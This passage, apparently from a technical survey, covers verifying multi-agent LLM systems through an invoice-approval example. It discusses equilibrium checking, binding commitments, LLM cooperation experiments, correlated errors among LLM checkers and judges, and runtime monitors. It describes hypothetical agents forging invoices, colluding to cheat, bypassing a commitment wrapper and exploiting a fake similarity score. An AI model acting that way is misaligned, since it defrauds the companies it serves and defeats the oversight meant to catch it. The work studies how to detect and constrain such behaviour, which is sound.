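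On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Two older tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, found medians of 4 and 2.5 nodes, with no more than 2 edges. These counts don't measure how many of the nodes and edges were correct. AgentFlow deliberately includes every connection the code permits, so some of its edges may never matter in practice.

### What each method says about the Checker

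The four methods answer different questions about the same agent.

| Method | Question | Answer in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence network | Who is indispensable? | The Checker, unless another agent can approve |
| Dependence in games | Who can bargain? | The Analyst and the Checker, if each can do the other a favour worth more than it costs |
| Influence diagram | Whose best decision may change if the Checker decides differently? | The Analyst's, and the Payer's if its operator is liable for forgeries |
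| Information graph | Whose inputs may change if the Checker changes? | The Payer's, and the Analyst's if the Checker can refuse or return invoices |

The answers are not interchangeable. If the company gives the Checker a stricter language model, the dependence network stays the same, because the new Checker can perform the same actions. But the Analyst may have a reason to forge less often or more carefully, and the Payer will receive fewer approvals.

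All four methods can miss dependencies that arise only while the system is running. Suppose the Analyst and the Checker share an account with a daily limit on calls to a language model. On most days the limit doesn't matter, but if the Analyst uses it up, the Checker can't examine anything until the next day. A dependence network includes this dependency only if the designer listed the calls as a shared resource. AgentFlow could show that both agents use the same model, but not how many calls they will make.

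Agents can also find new partners during a run, for example through A2A's Agent Cards, so source code may show that the Analyst can delegate work but not to whom. Even if the customer discovers that the supplier's Analyst relies on a third company's agent to read delivery records, the customer probably can't get that agent's code. Message logs can reveal such partners afterwards, but not a fallback agent that hasn't been used yet.

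## Will agents with different goals keep to the cooperative plan?

The supplier and the customer could agree to exchange favours, but once the supplier has sent full paperwork, the customer's side still gains by letting its Checker decide slowly. Game theorists usually study this problem with a standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
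|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, the two players can get 3 each by cooperating, and alternating-time temporal logic can express that ability. But the outcome is unstable, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Defecting is therefore the dominant choice, and in the only Nash equilibrium both players defect and get 1 each.

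A contract can change this. Suppose a player who defects must pay an amount t to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − t, or t > 2. Against a defector, it is better if t > 1. Any payment t above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant.

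This calculation assumes that defectors always have to pay. If only half of defections are discovered, the payment must be more than 4. It is easy to prove from a message log that a decision was slow, but harder to prove that it was careless. The calculation also assumes that whoever controls the agent cares about the money. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that it is less clear whether AI agents respond to incentives as human workers do, since this depends on their training. A penalty would probably have to work through the Checker's operator, who can change the Checker's prompt or language model.

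### Which properties hold if every agent pursues its goal?

Ordinary model checking can be too cautious because it covers every run, including those in which agents act against their own interests. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose best strategy is to stay locked in a garage if all other drivers might be conspiring to kill its passenger.

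Rational verification considers only the runs that agents would have reason to produce. *Rational verification*, a 2021 survey by Abate, Wooldridge and colleagues, defines it as checking whether a temporal logic formula holds in some or all equilibria of a system. The designer gives each agent i a goal γᵢ, usually in LTL. The agent prefers any run that satisfies γᵢ to any run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. Let NE(G) be the set of Nash equilibria of the game G, and let π(σ) be the run that a strategy profile σ produces. For a requirement φ, the designer can ask:

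- **E-Nash:** does π(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE(G)?
- **A-Nash:** does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(G)?

If the game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is trivially yes, so the designer should check that one exists.

In the payment model, the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer failed because the Checker could keep returning an invoice forever. If the Checker's goal is to satisfy this requirement, it could have reached that goal in any run where the request never gets an answer by refusing the invoice. Such a run can't come from a Nash equilibrium, so the requirement holds in every equilibrium even though it fails in some runs.

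The result depends on the agents' goals. Suppose the Checker's operator earns a fee for an approval, so the Checker's goal is ◇approved, while the Analyst and the Payer both have the goal ◇paid. The Analyst has only a forged invoice. In one Nash equilibrium, the Checker's strategy is to refuse the invoice, so the Analyst never submits it. The Analyst can't gain by submitting it, and the Checker can't gain by switching to approval, because no invoice arrives. But the Checker's threat to refuse isn't credible, since its operator would lose the fee if it refused a submitted invoice.

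A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats. It requires each agent's strategy to be a best response after every possible history, including those the plan never reaches. In this example, every subgame perfect equilibrium ends with the company paying the forged invoice.

### How EVE searches for equilibria

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, present a tool called the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). It looks for a Nash equilibrium in three steps:

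1. It turns each agent's goal into an automaton that reads the run and keeps track of progress towards the goal, then combines these automata with the game. In the resulting parity game, each state has a number for each agent. An agent reaches its goal if the smallest of its numbers that recurs for ever is even.
2. It picks a set of agents as the winners, who will reach their goals. For each loser, it computes the states from which all the other agents could together keep that loser from its goal. It then removes every part of the game where a loser could escape this punishment by changing its own move.
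3. It searches the rest of the game for an infinite path on which all the winners reach their goals. If there is one, the agents can follow it in equilibrium, because any loser who departs from it gains nothing. If there is none, EVE tries another set of winners.

To answer E-Nash, EVE looks for a path that also satisfies φ. To answer A-Nash, it looks for an equilibrium that violates φ.

The first step can produce a game whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the goals. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. The number of possible sets of winners also doubles with each extra agent. In one test, servers chose when to exchange updates. With six servers, a model with only 64 states, EVE took under six minutes to check a property of every equilibrium. With seven, it had not finished at the two-hour time limit.

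Simpler goals help. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study goals of the form

(□◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψₘ) → (□◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₙ)

where each ψ and φ is a condition on a single state. If all the conditions on the left keep recurring, so must all those on the right. "If invoices keep arriving, answers keep coming" has this form. When the agents' goals and the requirement all have it, rational verification takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents. If agents care about long-run average payoffs instead, and only the requirement has this form, the problem is NP-complete. With partial information, Gutierrez and colleagues note, rational verification is undecidable.

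All these methods require the agents' goals as input. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not require a model, in advance, of how actions change the system's state, but it still requires a stated goal for each agent. A supplier might misstate its goals, and a language model might not pursue the goal in its prompt consistently.

Sometimes a designer can get a better equilibrium by changing the environment. In one of EVE's examples, two robots start at opposite corners of a grid, and each must reach the other's corner without ever standing still. With one arrangement of obstacles, no equilibrium lets both arrive without colliding, because one robot has no safe place to move back and forth while the other passes. A different arrangement gives both robots such a place, so a safe equilibrium exists.

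### Making a promise binding

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed another way to change the game in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It needs no payments and works even if the players meet only once. But it is fragile, since two programs that differ by a single comma would defect against each other. It also works poorly for language models, because companies rarely share their agents' code and reading a prompt doesn't reveal what the model will do.

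*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) replaces code reading with a wrapper, software through which all the agents must act. Each agent attests whether it will cooperate or defect, and the wrapper makes this attestation binding. Ondras proved the main result in Lean, the proof checker that Bollig and colleagues used for ZipperGen.

The theorem is about games with the payoff order of the Stag Hunt. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together and get 3 each. Hunting hares earns 1, whatever the other hunter does, and hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in this game, but each hunter may choose hares for fear that the other will. For two players, with equal or unequal payoffs, and for larger groups, the proof establishes that:

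- attesting "cooperate" is never worse for an agent than attesting "defect", and is sometimes better;
- mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium that the agents could not improve on without making one of them worse off.

The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gets more by defecting against a cooperator (5) than by cooperating (3). It also assumes that every agent goes through the wrapper. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a companion paper, identifies one further unproved assumption, that an attestation faithfully reflects the agent's intent. The Lean code states this as an explicit condition and includes an example that fails it. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware and digital identities might help meet the condition in practice. The Lean proof therefore shows that cooperation follows from the assumptions,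 but not that any real agent satisfies them. For example, a Payer with its own bank login could attest "cooperate" and then send money without using the wrapper.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) focuses on enforcement. The agent runs in an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. With each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the operation. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if it is correct.

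In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then requests a rating and gets 5, which is too low. The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros, so the family can't withhold it, and releases it only when the agent proves that the family has a visa and rooms for all three nights.

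This protects both sides even if the agent is malicious, because the guarantee makes no assumption about the agent. The guarantee depends on the Airlock's software, the proof checker and accurate descriptions of the tools. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", perhaps a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats its verdict as true. If the Checker were the expert on invoices, a forgery that fooled it would satisfy the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues work out the construction for one agent under one contract, so a contract between two agents that penalises whichever one defects would need further work.

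### Four mechanisms with the same guarantee

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of mechanism that can make cooperation rational for selfish agents:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and again and can see one another's recent moves.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see their new partner's record. In the version called Reputation+, they also see the records of that partner's past partners, and so on. Reputation− leaves these out.
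- **Mediation:** players may let a mediator act for them. Its plan is public, for example "cooperate if everyone has delegated to me, otherwise defect".
- **Contracting:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Their theorem starts from a Nash equilibrium s* of the original game and an outcome a that every player strictly prefers:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i

Under mediation and contracting, the players can then get the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and Reputation+ if another round is likely enough. For Reputation−, the result is only a Nash equilibrium.

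The proofs rely on a threat to return to s* after any departure from a. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. The threat works if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least ½. Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8 in their main experiments.

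The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but bad ones exist too. For example, in these dilemmas it is an equilibrium for everyone to defect in every round and reject every contract.

### What language models did with them

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models). They told each model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other; a trust game; a three-player public goods game; and the Stag Hunt.

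The scores below are averages over the first four games, with the Stag Hunt reported separately. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
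| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With contracting, the group recovered about 80% of the possible gain. The ranking of mediation and repetition is less certain, because their results overlap within the margins of error (0.082 and 0.141).

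Scores under contracting also varied widely between models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, while Claude scored 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Scores can exceed 1 because a contract can transfer money from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A company whose agent signs such contracts could do worse than the average.

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that "strategic legibility" may explain why mechanisms with equal guarantees gave unequal results. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. But to use reputation, an agent must interpret a partner's history and guess what it implies about the future.

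Several results fit this explanation. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Giving the models more history made them cooperate less. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, which suggests that they were not using the records to reward cooperation. But legibility doesn't obviously explain why the models cooperated more under reputation when further rounds were less likely, which should have weakened their incentive to cooperate.

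The experiment's procedures probably mattered too. Under mediation and contracting, every model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted for one. A single good proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate, so weaker models could benefit from a stronger model's idea. Under reputation, each model had to work out its own strategy, and the group had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. Tewolde therefore cautions that the study compared particular implementations, and that other implementations could produce a different ranking.

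Contracting was the only mechanism that failed to solve the Stag Hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for them. Requiring everyone to accept a contract also matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier economic result that players don't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can only promise payments unilaterally.

Tewolde proposes that developers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies publish. It would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the implementation the developers tested, its measured performance and any safety failures. For a payment system, developers could use the card to warn that a contract's guarantee depends on detecting defections, and to report how often the system detected them in tests.

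A newer mechanism is similar to program equilibrium, but instead of each other's code, agents see a score for how similarly they make decisions. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperated more when the score was higher. But whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary made little difference, so a dishonest agent could probably gain their cooperation with a made-up score.

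### Falling short of the best deal

Agents can also keep to an agreement that wastes much of what they could have gained. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* measures this waste in negotiations designed for MCP and A2A, protocols that leave the terms of a deal to the agents. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, while the other values A at 1 and B at 2. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers and is worth 400 points in total. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields 300, or 75% of the optimum.

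The researchers compared free conversation, a fixed message format, and the same format with software that checks each message. If a message breaks a rule, for example by offering more than 100 units, the software returns it to the sender for repair. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models, which always negotiated with copies of themselves. When the agents reached a deal, they achieved these average shares of the optimum:

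| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

Repair mainly made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model and from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one. The averages hardly changed, as one would expect, because an equal split breaks no rule and leaves the software nothing to repair. With the fixed format, the agents always reached a deal, compared with 90% of free conversations for the smaller model and 93% for the larger one. The 90% is probably too low, since two of the smaller model's three apparent failures were agreements that the software hadn't recognised.

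The same models also bid in a sealed-bid auction with three bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In theory, a bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. With each model, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions. That bidder bid its true value of 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would have missed this difference. In another auction, a bid of 75 could have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80.

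In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide work. They agreed in one of 24 attempts, partly because of the task's design. The models were small and the tasks simple, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger models. But the auction does show why a company should retest an agent after changing its language model, even if the rules stay the same.

### Cooperation against outsiders

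All these methods can also support cooperation that harms others. Two suppliers that agree to keep their prices high are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the other. If they sign a contract with a penalty for undercutting, both do better and their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion, and Tewolde argues that tests should examine who benefits from cooperation and whom it harms.

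A Nash equilibrium can leave room for collusion because it rules out only the gains an agent could make by deviating alone. Suppose the Analyst gains nothing by inflating an invoice while the Checker is honest, and the Checker gains nothing by approving everything while the Analyst is honest. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, although the two could cheat together and share the proceeds. A strong Nash equilibrium rules out such joint deviations. Gutierrez and colleagues discuss it as an alternative, but EVE checks only for ordinary Nash equilibria. A company worried about fraud would therefore also need to check what the Analyst and the Checker could gain together, including any payments between them outside the system.

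## Do agents that check one another fail independently?

Even an honest Checker may approve a bad invoice, because it can make the same mistake as the Analyst. Companies therefore add reviewers or let several agents vote, hoping one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the agents' errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's.

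Suppose three Checkers examine every invoice, each errs on 10% of them, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two err on the same invoice is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term covers the three ways exactly two can err, and the second covers all three erring. Voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose that 3 of the 10 percentage points have a shared cause, such as a type of forgery that the Checkers' common language model never recognises. Whenever this cause occurs, all three err. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and often use the beta-factor model to describe it. The model splits an error rate p into a shared part, βp, and an independent part. Here p is 0.1 and β is 0.3, so the shared part is 0.03. On the other 97% of invoices, each Checker errs independently with probability

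q = (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.97 ≈ 0.072

The majority errs whenever the shared cause occurs, and also when at least two Checkers happen to err by themselves:

0.03 + 0.97 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.03 + 0.014 = 0.044

More Checkers would help much less than the independent calculation suggests, because the error rate can't fall below the shared 3%.

| Checkers | Majority's error rate if errors are independent | Majority's error rate with the shared cause |
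|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

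Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct in more than 99% of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused them. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0.

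Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and didn't show that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the technique still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

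P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs therefore tend to fail together simply because some inputs are hard for all of them.

Suppose each Checker errs on 5% of routine invoices and 55% of difficult ones, and one invoice in ten is difficult. Its average error rate is again 10%. A majority of three errs on 6.4% of invoices, more than twice the 2.8% expected if the Checkers erred independently. Five Checkers reduce this to 6.0%, but adding more raises it towards 10%. On a difficult invoice each Checker is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

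Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe such differences between inputs. The same objection applies to the beta factor, β, which could badly understate how often Checkers fail together on forgeries if it is estimated mostly from routine invoices.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these 48 failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

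### How often language models err alike

Programs provide only indirect evidence about Checkers, but researchers have also compared language models' answers and judgements directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

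This measure doesn't help with a Checker that can only approve or refuse, because two Checkers that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong on the same invoice. For this, researchers record a 1 for each item a model gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation ρ between two models' records. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often both models accept a false claim:

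P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims. If two Checkers each approve 10% of forgeries and ρ is 0.3, they both approve the same forgery 3.7% of the time, rather than the 1% expected under independence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families (a family usually consists of one developer's related models). The models judged, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of "effective" votes, the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information:

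effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, adding more models could never raise the panel above about 2.6 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may have been reasonable answers, since Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, and people disagreed about many items. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result.

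Using models from different families reduces the correlation only slightly. The table includes results from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

| Measurement | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
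|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. With the first classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With the second, the rate was higher in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. One reason is that a less similar model may also be less accurate. Suppose a Checker approves 10% of forgeries. With an equally accurate partner and a correlation of 0.36, both approve 4.2%. With a partner that approves 15% and a correlation of 0.26, both approve 4.3%, despite the lower correlation.

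Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size make more similar errors. They also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. It found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A company that upgrades both its Analyst and its Checker may therefore get fewer errors overall, but the Checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

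Changing the prompt barely makes models' failures more independent. Kohli's panel still had about 2.2 effective votes with a reworded prompt, and only 1.9 when the models reasoned step by step. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages with three kinds of prompt. The kind of prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a second check would be most useful.

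### How errors spread along a chain

Agents in a chain can also pass errors on, because each uses information from the one before. If the Analyst misreads 1,000 euros as 10,000 and the Checker examines only the Analyst's summary, the Checker will probably approve the wrong amount.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for such chains in financial institutions. Each agent has its own risk score, based on the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. Its ancestors are all the agents whose output reaches it, directly or through others. If an agent fails a validation test, every agent downstream of it is blocked. The composite score is

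composite risk = own risk + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors)

If the Analyst failed its test, the Checker's score would rise by 15 and the Payer's by 20, because one of the Payer's ancestors would have failed and another would be blocked.

Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights 15 and 5 without an empirical basis, and tested the method only in a simulation of 17 agents with synthetic data. When one agent failed, the method blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. This shows that the rule works as designed, but not that a failed ancestor is three times as dangerous as a blocked one.

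The choice of weights can change which agent looks riskier. In the simulation, an agent that calculates financial exposure scores 33.2 and one that formats reports scores 29.8. If the weight for blocked ancestors were 10 instead of 5, the report formatter would score 39.8, while the exposure calculator would stay at 33.2 because it has no blocked ancestors. The method would allow a weight of 10, since it requires only that this weight be smaller than the one for failed ancestors.

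Narayanan and Nagaraj use the score only to report severity, which limits the damage. The graph alone determines which agents are blocked, so their proof that a failure blocks exactly the agents downstream of it holds for any weights. Blocking everything downstream is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how errors spread. The Payer gets the same penalty whether the Checker catches nearly all of the Analyst's errors or none. The graph also has no arrow between two agents that share only a language model, although Narayanan and Nagaraj require every affected agent to be retested when a provider changes its model.

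A model can instead give each link a probability of passing on a failure. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (La, 2017) does this for systems such as power grids, where an agent's chance of failing depends on how many of the agents it relies on have failed. A company could estimate these probabilities by putting errors into the Analyst's output and counting how many lead to a wrong payment.

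A test of the Checker should include errors that the Analyst has actually made, because the Checker may be worse at catching those than errors invented by testers. Suppose the Analyst errs on 10% of invoices, and the Checker catches 90% of invented errors but only 60% of the Analyst's own. Tests that use only invented errors would give an estimate that 1% of invoices have an uncaught error, when the true figure is 4%.

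### When redundancy deserves credit

Checking can still help when errors are correlated. In the calculation with a shared cause, three Checkers reduced the error rate from 10% to 4.4%. The panel in *SynthAVE* had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge.

Ron and colleagues also found that voting helped when they combined their 48 programs into every possible group of three. Average failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so much of this improvement came from outvoting it. Voting couldn't remove the common geometric mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million tests.

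Before relying on a group of Checkers, a company would need to run all of them on the same invoices, for which the correct answers are known, and record which ones err together. It should report results for routine and difficult invoices separately, because an overall average can hide that the group does worse than a single Checker on forgeries. It should also compare the group with its best member. In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In two other tests, the best model beat the panel.

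Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as the improvement that voting achieves divided by the improvement it would achieve if failures were independent. In the example with a shared cause, voting removes 5.6 of a possible 7.2 percentage points of error, or 78%. Their own groups of five programs achieved only 44%, and groups from a single model achieved 24%.

If the correct answers aren't known, a company can still detect some shared errors with a method from Gorbett and colleagues. The company asks two Checkers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "the invoice is for more than the order" and "the invoice is not for more than the order". If both Checkers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. A low count of these cases doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because two Checkers that consistently give the same wrong answer never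 contradict themselves.

The rarer joint failures have to be, the more tests a company needs. To show with 95% confidence that two Checkers will both approve a forgery less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need to test about 3,000 representative forgeries and see no joint approvals. For one in a million, it would need about three million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

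## What can be checked while the agents are running?

Testing can't rule out very rare failures, and a proof about a model doesn't apply to an agent that departs from the model. A company can also watch what its agents do. Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a formal specification, usually during the run. A program called a monitor does this by reading events one at a time. It doesn't need a model of the agents, so it works whatever the Checker's language model outputs.

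### Building a monitor

A monitor sees only the beginning of a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. For a formula φ and the events u seen so far, the verdict is:

- **true** if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- **false** if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- **undecided** otherwise.

The monitor for "no payment before approval", ¬(¬approved U paid), needs three states:

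| State | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undecided | Violated if *paid* holds; Satisfied if *approved* holds without *paid*; otherwise Waiting |
| Satisfied | true | Satisfied |
| Violated | false | Violated |

It gives these verdicts on a good and a bad trace:

| Trace | Verdict after each step |
|---|---|
| Idle, Submitted, Approved, Paid | undecided, undecided, true, true |
| Idle, Submitted, Paid | undecided, undecided, false |

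On the good trace, the verdict becomes true as soon as the Checker approves, because nothing that happens later can violate the formula. Even a second payment of the same invoice wouldn't change the verdict, so a company that wants to prevent double payments needs another formula. If the Checker refuses the invoice, the verdict stays undecided forever, because the fact that a refused invoice can't be paid later isn't built into the monitor.

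Software can build such monitors. It constructs two automata, one that accepts the infinite traces satisfying φ and one that accepts those violating it. In each automaton, it marks the states from which an accepted trace is still possible. The verdict is false if the events so far lead to no marked state in the first automaton, and true if they lead to none in the second. The software then merges the two automata into one machine and removes redundant states. In the worst case, the size of this machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues tried a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

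The formula doesn't distinguish between invoices, so an approval of invoice 17 would also permit payment of invoice 18. A company could run a separate monitor for each invoice or use a richer logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a logic that can express "for every object, an irreversible action on it requires a prior approval for it".

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

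◇answered is a liveness property, so no finite trace can refute it. The monitor can return true once the answer arrives, but never false.

A monitor is useless for the requirement that *every* request eventually gets an answer, □(requested → ◇(paid ∨ refused)), because its verdict is always undecided. After any finite trace, the agents could still satisfy the requirement by answering everything and receiving no more requests, or violate it by leaving some request open forever. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no further events can ever lead to a verdict. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an undecided verdict doesn't by itself mean that the trace is ugly. For example, the approval monitor starts out undecided, but an approval or a payment would lead to a verdict.

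A deadline solves the problem. If the Checker must answer within 48 hours, the monitor can start a clock when the Analyst submits the invoice and return false if 48 hours pass without an answer. It has to check the clock even when nothing happens, because a missed deadline produces no event. *Monitoring of real-time properties* shows how to build monitors for a version of LTL with clocks.

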